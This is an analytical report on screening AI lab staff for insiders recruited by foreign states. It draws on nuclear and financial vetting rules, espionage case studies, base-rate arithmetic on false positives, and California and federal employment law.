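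### The savings, the objections and the timetable

The whole package is estimated to save about $45 million to $52 million a year, depending on the discount rate. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) described the package as an "omnibus", and the proposal does not include a separate estimate of the savings from vetting.

The agency estimates that its changes to Part 73, which covers guards, barriers and cybersecurity as well as vetting, will save about 25,600 hours of paperwork a year across 56 operators and applicants. That is roughly 460 hours each, or about a quarter of one employee's working year, and vetting would account for only some of it. The estimate leaves out costs such as buying credit reports, but it suggests that the larger savings are elsewhere, probably in guards and drug testing.

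The Union of Concerned Scientists also focuses on other parts of the package. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks whose radiation release could exceed that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also objects that plants could rely entirely on local police for an armed response, which the proposal would allow only with the Commission's approval.

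His statement does not mention credit rechecks, audits or background investigations, so it gives little reason to think those changes are dangerous. He does complain that the NRC recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had created after September 11. If the agency now has less security expertise, there is less reason to trust the promise that its inspectors will notice what less frequent audits miss.

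The agency does not appear to have issued a final security rule by late November 2026, although it had finished other rules under the same presidential order. One of them, on hearings in licensing disputes, appeared on November 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The security rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and operators would have to comply within 180 days of publication. If the agency publishes the rule on January 11, 2027, as expected, operators would have until about July 10.

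### How good the evidence is for each check

**Criminal records.** A search is cheap and keeps out some people with a relevant history. The bank study suggests that it would miss about three-quarters of insiders even if employers refused everyone with an arrest. Continuous notification lets employers learn of arrests sooner, but it would still miss most of these insiders because they had no arrest to report.

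**Credit history.** Evidence that credit history predicts misconduct in general is weak. *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth et al., 2012) compared employees' credit scores with their supervisors' ratings. People with better scores did their jobs somewhat better, but the scores did not predict misconduct at work. The sample was small, and few of these employees would have had a chance to do anything serious. Sudden debt could still matter where bribery is a risk. On the evidence so far, the NRC's decision to keep the first credit check and drop the rest is defensible where the concern is sabotage, but an employer that fears theft should be more cautious about copying it.

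No public study seems to compare the later conduct of nuclear workers who passed the psychological tests with that of workers who failed, since most who failed were never let in. The closest research is on integrity tests, which employers use to predict dishonesty. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012) combined many studies of these tests. The tests predicted misconduct fairly well when employees reported it themselves, with a correlation of about 0.42. For misconduct documented in other ways, such as in company records, the correlation was about 0.15, which explains only about 2 percent of the differences between people. These results may not carry over to the nuclear assessment, which looks for psychological disturbance.

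The best support for checking with former employers and references comes from finance, where past misconduct among advisers strongly predicts further misconduct. The check works only if the former employer noticed the misconduct and is willing to talk about it.

**Behavioral observation.** The evidence for behavioral observation is strongest for preventing sabotage, because colleagues had noticed something about most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study. It is much weaker for preventing theft for money. Operators could learn more from their own files by counting how many reports led to a justified withdrawal of access and how many concerned someone who turned out to be harmless. An AI lab has good reason to adopt behavioral observation to protect its training runs from sabotage, but it would do better to focus on access logs to prevent theft of model weights.

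No culprit was identified at San Onofre or Doel, so better background checks might not have helped either plant. A record of who was near the generator or the valve might have helped, and so might a rule that nobody works on such equipment alone. These measures do not depend on trust, so they restrain even a dishonest worker who has passed vetting. An operator can test them by sending someone in alone to see whether anyone objects.

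## Screening for insiders recruited by a foreign state

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission focuses on non-state attackers, and the financial rules target fraud. A foreign intelligence service can be more patient than a thief, waiting years for an employee to reach a useful job, and it may have power over the employee's relatives.

A foreign state can gain an insider at a company in four ways. It can plant someone who already works for it, recruit an existing employee, pressure one through relatives or debts, or accept an employee who volunteers. A check before hiring can reveal only ties to the state that already exist, so the value of such checks depends on how common each route is.

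### Americans who spied

The best public evidence comes from a Defense Department research center that has collected espionage cases since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses in that period. The table covers the 67 who began in 1990 or later.

| Americans who began spying in 1990 or later | Share |
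|---|---|
| Volunteered | 60% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | about 24% |
| Recruited by family or friends | about 16% |
| Aged 40 or older when they began | 51% |
| Received no payment | 68% |
| Had money as a motive | 28% |
| Had divided loyalties as a motive | 22% |
| Held no security clearance when they began | 43% |

Most of these people volunteered, usually by contacting a foreign embassy. Half were at least 40 when they started, so many had probably passed their first background check long before there was anything to find. Three-quarters succeeded in passing information.

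The 67 include people who leaked secrets to the press and some who dealt only with undercover FBI agents. Those people count as volunteers, and many were never paid, which raises both percentages. The study also leaves out spies who were never caught. It covers only American citizens, so it doesn't measure how often foreign employees spy, which matters to AI labs that have many of them.

The 62 people without clearances across the whole period are relevant to a lab deciding whom to vet. About a third worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and another ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job, as a former lab engineer could.

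### People planted before they were hired

A planted insider may use a false identity or a real one. Only the false identity gives an identity check anything to find.

North Korea has placed many remote workers at American companies under stolen or borrowed names, mainly to earn wages for the government. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

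Ordinary background checks work poorly against applicants who use someone else's identity, because the checks examine that other person's past. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who had passed four video interviews. The background check had found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The company discovered the problem when the new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

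A nuclear plant would be harder to enter this way, because the applicant has to appear in person with photo identification and then turn up for work. An AI lab could require the same, and check that the person who comes to collect a laptop is the one it interviewed. Meeting the applicant is probably more useful against this kind of insider than any other check in a nuclear program.

An agent with a real identity is much harder to find. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. From 1989 she worked as a lawyer for a series of US government agencies, and Herbig reports that she sent Cuba top secret information during the 1990s. The nuclear industry's three-year employment check would have gone back only to 1986, after her recruitment and her secret trip to Cuba for training in 1985, and a longer check would have shown that she had been a student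 with good references.

Velazquez also recruited a fellow student, Ana Belen Montes, who became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. According to the FBI's account, a colleague reported her in 1996 on only a gut feeling. A security official interviewed her, but she admitted nothing and he filed the matter away. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered her. The colleague's report was correct, but it became useful only when the government had its own intelligence to compare it with.

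### People recruited in the job

Benjamin Bishop was a retired Army officer with a top secret clearance, working as a contractor in Hawaii. In 2011, at age 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference and began an affair with her. She asked for help with her research, and his answers included classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defense.

A check at hiring could not have predicted this. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he disguised the woman on the form by changing her name to a man's. The rules for nuclear plants, banks and broker-dealers don't require staff to report foreign contacts. Such a requirement can't force anyone to be honest, but it gives an employer that discovers a false answer grounds to act without first proving espionage.

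Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of working for Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships in the Middle East from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two $100,000 transfers, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. A jury convicted him in 2022. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one count, for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried it in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

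The other employee, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, according to prosecutors. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial.

A credit check would not have revealed the payments to Abouammo, because a credit report lists a person's debts, not the gifts or payments they receive. Brokerages review their brokers' trading accounts, but those reviews wouldn't normally reveal a watch or a transfer to a bank account either. Alzabarah's searches were easier to detect, since Twitter's systems recorded them and his job did not require him to read users' private data.

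### People under pressure

Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) lists threats to American AI companies, including employees whose authoritarian home countries have pressured them into spying. Coercion is not among the four most common motives in the recent cases Herbig studied. It may be more common among foreign nationals, whom she did not study, because more of them have parents or siblings living under the government that wants the information.

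Suppose a foreign official threatens to have an engineer's brother fired unless the engineer describes his lab's next model. The engineer has no criminal record, pays his bills and has excellent references. The lab might know that he has a brother abroad, but thousands of researchers whom nobody has threatened also have a brother abroad. Colleagues might notice that he seems anxious or has started asking about projects outside his own work.

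Debt is easier to find, through the credit check at hiring or a repeat of it. Nuclear investigators ask references about coercion and bribery, which is the closest any of these programs comes to asking about recruitment, but a reference can only guess unless they know of a particular debt or threat.

Someone under pressure may also want help. If the engineer expects the lab to suspend him or tell the immigration authorities, he will probably say nothing. If he expects it to find him a lawyer and put him in touch with the FBI, he might report the threat before he has given anything away, which is earlier than any of the checks would catch it.

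### People who volunteer

Robert Hoffman served 20 years in the US Navy, where he worked with submarine sensors. A few months before he retired in 2011, he traveled to Belarus and boasted on social media that he had visited its president. The FBI took an interest and sent him a letter, posing as a Russian. Within hours he agreed to help, and he later left three sets of classified information, written from memory, in a hollow at the base of a tree. He said he needed money and liked the thrill.

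Hoffman had already left the Navy when he made the offer, so it could no longer observe him. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer who was angry about his retirement terms, took classified documents with him when he left in 1989 and later tried to sell them for $100,000. A colleague might have heard him complain, and a check of what he took with him might have found the documents.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with money problems, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1985. He later bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. A colleague who knew his finances reported her suspicions in 1989, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. His case is the strongest argument for looking at unexplained wealth, even though most recent spies in Herbig's study received no payment.

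Infrequent rechecks can also miss a spy. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and blamed an expensive divorce. He did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. His spying lasted 29 months, so a nuclear plant's three-year cycle of credit and criminal checks could have missed all of it.

The table sets out what each check might reveal about each kind of insider.

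| Route | Identity | Criminal record | Credit | References | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, false identity | Good chance before hiring, if in person | Usually describes someone else | Usually describes someone else | May expose invented jobs | Some chance, from the first day |
| Planted, real identity | Nothing | Rarely anything | Rarely anything | Little | Some chance, over years |
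| Recruited in the job | Nothing | Rarely anything | New debts, at a recheck | Nothing, if contacted only at hiring | Best chance, after recruitment |
| Under pressure | Nothing | Rarely anything | Debts, at hiring or a recheck | Possibly a known weakness | Some chance, if the person is visibly anxious |
| Volunteer | Nothing | Occasionally, an earlier theft | Debts, at hiring or a recheck | Possibly an old grievance | Fair chance, if angry or suddenly rich |

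### Two engineers at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a company in China, and by early 2023 he had founded his own, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the job talks nor his company. They also alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google ID card to make it look as if he was at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

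In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. That was more than the standard range of zero to six months, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

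So none of the convictions that still stand establishes that Ding was an agent of China. He might only have wanted to get rich there. A lab would suffer much the same loss either way, so it has reason to watch for undisclosed outside jobs without trying to work out who is behind them. Brokers must tell their firms about outside work, and a similar duty at Google would have forced Ding to disclose his roles at the companies or lie about them. A check in 2019 could not have found either role because he took them up years later.

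Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Yet the theft went on for about a year. Someone used a badge in California while its owner was presenting to investors in China, a contradiction Google could have looked for.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025. Staff had found a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to be there. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him looking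 behind the television. He had also used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on the former OpenAI engineer's computer, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he made them (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026)). Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, reported that he had made 20 round trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, and that a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there.

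Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. He is charged only with illegally intercepting conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, after his lawyer argued that month that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was a foreign agent. Prosecutors had replied that the investigation was not finished.

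The usual checks would probably not have flagged Alfozan. He had been a permanent resident since 2020, and an online profile that Reuters could not verify listed earlier jobs at Meta and Microsoft. The job offer and the travel might have come up if OpenAI had asked, but many loyal engineers receive job offers from their home countries and visit their families several times a year. OpenAI identified him through the device, the camera footage and the record of his questions. It said it had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

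### Five insiders among 5,000 people

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and a foreign state has recruited five of them. A check flags 10 percent of recruited insiders and 5 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 0.5 recruited insiders (5 × 0.10) and about 250 innocent people (4,995 × 0.05).

Suppose five of an organization's 5,000 staff are insiders, and a check flags 10 percent of insiders and 5 percent of everyone else. Being flagged would raise the odds that someone is an insider from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 500. There is a 59 percent chance that the check flags none of the five (0.9⁵). If it does flag one, an investigator still has to recognize that person among about 250 others, most of whom have ordinary explanations. At ten hours a file, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

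The result depends on the assumptions, so the table varies them one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 250 | 1 in 500 |
| Only 1 insider among the 5,000 | 0.1 | 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 50 insiders among the 5,000 | 5 | 248 | 1 in 50 |
| Check flags 50% of insiders | 2.5 | 250 | 1 in 100 |
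| Check flags 1% of innocent people | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Check flags 50% of insiders and 1% of innocent people | 2.5 | 50 | 1 in 21 |
| Lab checks only 200 people with the most sensitive access, 2 of them insiders | 0.2 | 10 | 1 in 50 |

Even if the lab had fifty insiders, which would be a disaster, screening would flag 49 innocent people for every insider it caught. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a security consultant says "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but this seems to be a rule of thumb. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions a former AI researcher's claim, made without evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

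The main advantage of checking only the 200 people with the most sensitive access is the smaller workload. An investigator could talk properly to each of the ten innocent people flagged and apologize afterwards. But this leaves three of the five insiders unexamined, and one of them might borrow a colleague's access, as the accomplices Herbig describes did.

A lab could protect more innocent staff by requiring two independent checks to agree before it investigates anyone, but it would also flag fewer insiders. With the starting figures, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 250 to about 12. The number of insiders flagged would fall to 0.05, or an average of one for every 20 times the lab repeated the exercise.

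If a yearly check wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent staff each time, and each year's mistakes were independent of the last, about 23 percent of innocent staff would come under suspicion at least once in five years (1 − 0.95⁵). In practice the mistakes would probably fall on the same people each time, such as those with family abroad, which is worse for them.

### Why screen at all

The arithmetic counts only the insiders a check catches, not those it deters from applying. To plant someone at a lab with thorough checks, a foreign service must find a qualified candidate with a real identity and a history that withstands scrutiny. That is harder than renting a stolen identity, and each failed attempt risks exposing the people behind it. The size of this deterrent effect is unknown, and it does little against someone who offers to help a foreign state five years after joining.

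Screening can also reduce the number of employees whom a foreign service could easily pressure. Most people in debt would never sell a secret, so a lab that learns an applicant has a large debt would do better to offer a loan, or keep them away from the model weights until they have repaid the debt, than to refuse to hire them. Staff who have already told their employer about a debt or an affair are harder to blackmail with it.

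Training probably helps for similar reasons. OpenAI has warned its staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen in on them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to Mint. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriended an employee at a playground and asked about work. An employee who knows this scenario might report such a stranger after the second conversation. No colleague would lose access, because the report would be about an outsider.

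Compared with a security clearance, though, the nuclear and financial programs lack four kinds of information that bear on recruitment by a state:

- **Foreign contacts.** Investigators do not routinely ask about relationships with foreign officials or approaches from recruiters.
- **Travel.** No rule requires staff to report trips abroad, so an employer may not know that a trip took place, let alone who paid for it.
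- **Unexplained wealth.** An employer rarely sees gifts, foreign accounts or money that goes to a relative.
- **Government intelligence.** An intercepted message or a defector may identify a spy whose file is spotless, but a private employer cannot collect such evidence.

The most serious limitation for AI labs is their lack of government intelligence. In 2006 the FBI began searching for a spy at the State Department, and the search led to Kendall Myers, who had worked for Cuba for almost 30 years with his wife's help. They took no payment, and he came from a wealthy family, so an employer would have learned very little from their finances. The government may be able to help AI labs with vetting, but a lab that works alone should not expect to find someone like Myers.

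A lab can itself ask staff about contacts, travel and outside income, and an honest answer will often resolve a concern. The answers mainly help with people who are careless or under pressure. Someone already working for a foreign service will lie, as Bishop did.

### Contacts and conduct instead of nationality

Excluding foreign employees, as some officials would prefer, would be no better at singling out insiders. Suppose that 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 people are foreign nationals, and that four of the five insiders are among them. Using nationality as the warning sign would flag 2,000 people, of whom four, or 1 in 500, are insiders. That is the same rate as the weak check in the starting case, but with eight times as many innocent people under suspicion. It would also miss the fifth insider.

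The assumption that four of the five are foreign favors the policy. In an earlier edition of Herbig's study, 65 percent of the American spies were born in the United States, according to Secrecy News. That figure shows that citizenship is not proof of loyalty, though it does not measure how often foreign nationals spy.

A lab that excluded people by nationality would lose many of the researchers it needs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The article recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, and cites arms export rules as a model. Those rules do not treat nationality alone as a reason to refuse access. In certain cases, a company can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular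 travel there, continuing contact with their agents, or business and financial ties.

A test of foreign ties is better than a test of nationality because it applies to an American with a consulting contract in Shanghai and can clear a Chinese engineer who has no such ties. But it could still flag many innocent people if a lab applied it mechanically. A researcher who visits her parents abroad twice a year and sends them money has travel and financial ties, but these are poor evidence against her if she tells the lab about them.

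Foreign ties should therefore lead to a conversation, and perhaps closer attention for the few people who can reach the most valuable files. Conduct should carry much more weight in decisions to remove someone. An employer can check whether someone hid a second job, lied about a foreign contact, copied files without a reason or repeatedly visited a room they had no work reason to enter. An innocent person can explain such conduct or show that it did not happen, but they cannot do the same for their place of birth.

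## What the law lets an AI lab do

Federal law requires nuclear plant operators and broker-dealers to vet staff. That duty gives them access to government records and exempts them from some rules that protect job applicants. An AI lab vets by choice, so it has to judge people's contacts and conduct under ordinary employment law, using records that any private employer can buy.

### Who can get a record from the FBI

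The FBI releases criminal records for hiring decisions only where a federal law, or a state law it has approved, authorizes the check. For nuclear plants, that law is section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986 and widened in 2005, and which requires operators to fingerprint people with unescorted access. For broker-dealers, it is section 17(f)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act. Public Law 92-544 has allowed insured banks to request these checks since 1972, but banks have no general duty to do so.

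None of these laws covers a company simply because it develops AI. California licenses security guards and takes their fingerprints, so the guard at a lab's entrance has probably passed an FBI check that the engineer who can read the model weights has not had.

The nuclear fingerprint rule published by FindLaw also restricts how an operator uses FBI records. The operator may use a person's record only to decide whether to grant them access, and may pass it to another operator only if the person asks in writing. It may not use the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age, or in a way that infringes First Amendment rights. A lab that wanted access to FBI records should expect the same restrictions.

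A state could pass its own law under the 1972 act, but the FBI would send the results to a government agency, not the lab. State officials would then have to judge the engineer themselves or give the lab a yes or no.

Labs in California also cannot ask applicants for a copy of their state criminal record, because it is a misdemeanor for an employer to request one. Labs can instead hire screening companies, which mostly search court files by name and date of birth. These searches miss convictions in counties the company didn't check, and may attribute a stranger's conviction to an applicant with a common name.

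### Telling applicants about the investigation

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report. The employer must disclose in a separate document that it may get the report, and must get the person's written permission. Before it turns someone down because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights.

California, where most leading labs are headquartered, goes further in its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Just Security explains that an employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report, whether or not it counts against them. Someone who sues over a violation can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, though the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions.

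Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. A planted applicant who read one would learn which of his ties the investigators had found and which they had missed.

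He has a point about applicants, but the California law lets an employer that suspects an existing employee of wrongdoing commission a report without telling them. OpenAI could therefore have hired investigators to look into Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging its conference room, once cameras had recorded him near the room. The law also applies mainly to reports from outside companies. If a lab's own staff interview an applicant about foreign contacts, the lab need not hand over their notes as an investigative report, although it must generally provide copies of any public records it collects.

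Federal agencies have a broader exception. In a national security investigation, the head of an agency can delay the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act would otherwise require. Private employers cannot delay the notice, even when the same foreign intelligence service is targeting them.

### Questions and tests that a plant can use and a lab can't

California's Fair Chance Act bars most employers from asking about criminal history until they have made a conditional offer. An employer that wants to withdraw the offer over a conviction must weigh the offense, the time since then and the nature of the job. It must also tell the applicant and allow at least five business days for a reply. The act exempts jobs for which another law requires a criminal record check, and this expressly includes checks required by the rules of securities self-regulatory bodies such as FINRA. The exemption is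 available to brokerages and nuclear plants but not to AI labs.

If the network administrator convicted seven years ago of stealing copper cable applied to a San Francisco lab a year from now, the lab's screening company could not report the conviction. California bars reports of convictions more than seven years old unless a regulator requires the employer to look for them. A city ordinance would also bar the lab from considering it. A nuclear operator would still see the conviction on his FBI record.

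Other parts of the nuclear program also run into state law:

| Nuclear practice | What a private lab in California can do |
|---|---|
| Credit report on every applicant | Only for certain jobs, including managers and people with access to trade secrets |
| Staff must report any arrest | May ask about charges still awaiting trial, but not arrests that ended without a conviction |
| Random drug tests for everyone with access | Legally risky outside safety-sensitive jobs |
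| Penalty for any confirmed marijuana test | No penalty based on traces that remain after the drug's effects have passed, for most jobs |

The exception for trade secrets lets a lab run credit checks on the people who handle model weights, who are also the staff for whom the checks are most useful. Random drug testing is harder to defend. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific* (1990), a California appeals court upheld an award of about $485,000 to a computer programmer whom a railroad had fired for refusing a random urine test. The railroad argued that it needed the tests for safety, but her job was not dangerous. A lab would have trouble showing that its programmers are different, since drug use has little to do with the theft of model weights.

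The Americans with Disabilities Act limits psychological testing by treating a test designed to reveal mental illness as a medical examination. An employer may require one of an applicant only after making a conditional offer, and must then require it of everyone entering the same type of job. It can withdraw the offer only for reasons related to the job. For existing staff, the employer generally needs evidence that a condition is affecting someone's work or making them dangerous, so a lab could not easily copy the nuclear industry's five-yearly reassessment of the critical group. A plant operator can defend its tests by citing the federal rule that requires them.

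Privacy law adds another risk in California. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson* (1991), an appeals court found that Target had probably violated the privacy of people applying to be store guards by giving them a psychological test with questions about religion and sex. Target settled before the state's highest court ruled, so the decision is not binding, but it suggests how a California court might view a software company's use of the nuclear industry's written tests.

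The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take lie detector tests. It exempts governments, and lets federal agencies test contractors' staff in some defense and intelligence work. A private employer can also request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as one caused by industrial espionage or sabotage.

If someone copied model weights from a server that twelve engineers could reach, the lab could ask for a polygraph test only from engineers it had reasonable grounds to suspect, and it would have to explain those grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. It could not dismiss anyone based on the result alone. California law also lets the engineers refuse. These limits seem a small loss to the lab, since some spies have kept working for a long time despite polygraph tests.

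### Nationality and export controls

A lab cannot ask only staff born in particular countries about their foreign contacts, because federal and California law prohibit discrimination by national origin. Federal immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from some permanent residents while checking its compliance with export rules. The safest approach is to ask everyone in the same role the same questions.

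Export rules give labs a lawful reason to screen some employees. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a license first. Just Security reports that each application covers one person and includes their résumé. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. No general exception comparable to the one for partner countries covers Chinese nationals.

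But these rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so even strict compliance would not have restricted his access to anything. A lab that relied on its export office to find insider threats would miss any who held green cards.

The government can also impose nationality limits suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. Another lab under a similar restriction would need to know within hours which of its employees were foreign persons, whether or not it considered nationality a sign of disloyalty.

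### Why labs can't easily share records

AI labs could try to build something like PADS, the nuclear industry's shared database, but four areas of law stand in the way.

A lab that warns a rival about a former engineer risks a defamation suit if the warning is wrong. California protects honest references, but mainly when the prospective employer asks for one, and not if the lab acts with malice. The state's Labor Code also makes it a crime to use a false statement to stop a former employee from finding work, and the employee can sue for triple damages. If a lab sends a statement about why someone left and nobody requested it, that counts as initial evidence of a violation. It would therefore be risky for labs to copy the rule that nuclear operators must send one another adverse news the same day, unasked.

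**Consumer reporting.** If one lab tells another about its own experience with an employee, the message is not a consumer report. An organization that regularly collects such accounts and supplies them to employers probably is a consumer reporting agency, even if it is a member-run nonprofit. It would have to investigate disputes, delete what it couldn't verify, and limit who could see the files. These would be good rules for any shared database, but following them costs money, and an employee suspected of being an insider threat could demand to see their own file.

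Antitrust law bars competing employers from agreeing on whom to hire. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over agreements not to recruit one another's staff, and later settled the cases. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled workers' claims for $415 million. A list of people whom every lab had promised to reject would invite similar lawsuits. Labs would be safer if an independent body held the records, the entries covered only specific misconduct, and each lab made its own hiring decisions. They could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan before they started.

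AI labs that share information about staff lack the legal protection Congress has given to similar sharing elsewhere. A bank is immune from liability when it tells another insured bank about suspected crimes without malice. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act similarly protects firms that exchange information about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as letting companies exchange threat intelligence "without liability or antitrust concerns", and reported that Congress had extended it in February only until the end of September 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the law covers technical signs of an attack, and companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. One lab could safely send another the address of a server that received stolen files, but probably not the employment history of the engineer who sent them.

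### Reports about colleagues

California protects staff who report danger as well as staff whom others report. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state, federal authorities or their managers that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, provided the employees reasonably believe it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

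The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An older state law protects everyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have neither protection.

Suppose a safety researcher tells the state that her lab has switched off a safeguard. A week later her manager reports that she has been opening files outside her project, and security suspends her access. If she sues under SB 53 and shows that her disclosure contributed to the decision, the lab must prove, to the same standard as a nuclear operator, that it would have suspended her access anyway. A log showing that other people lost access for opening similar files would help the lab's case, but vague criticism from her manager would not.

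In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Ziosi (2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. For vetting, the state could help most by explaining how labs can, without appearing to retaliate, investigate a person who has made a protected report.

Staff also have political rights at work that limit what a lab should ask their colleagues to report. California bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or affiliations. A lab that worries someone will leak model weights out of conviction should train staff to report unexplained copying or lies about access, but not attendance at protests.

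### What the government has offered

The strongest offer of help with vetting is a brief mention in President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026. It directs the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

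The agencies had 120 days, or until about October 3, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum does not require any agency to help with vetting, depends on Congress providing the money, and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The FBI, which holds the fingerprint records, received the memorandum but is not among the agencies the provision puts in charge.

There seems to be no public report that any lab had received vetting help by the end of November. Such help might be under way in secret, as one would expect if it involved classified intelligence. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the CIA has opened an office for corporate partnerships and that the NSA is creating a center focused on AI, but the work it describes is about agencies' own use of AI.

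OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that watch its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities, and that governments or competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Former officers know how foreign services recruit, but they can no longer search the government's files.

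Government help would be most valuable if an agency checked names against its intelligence and kept the results to itself. Just Security suggests that labs could receive only a recommendation about access, so the sensitive findings would stay out of any report the applicant can request. This arrangement is a practical answer to Lyons's objection, and the only option here that could reveal a spy with a clean record.

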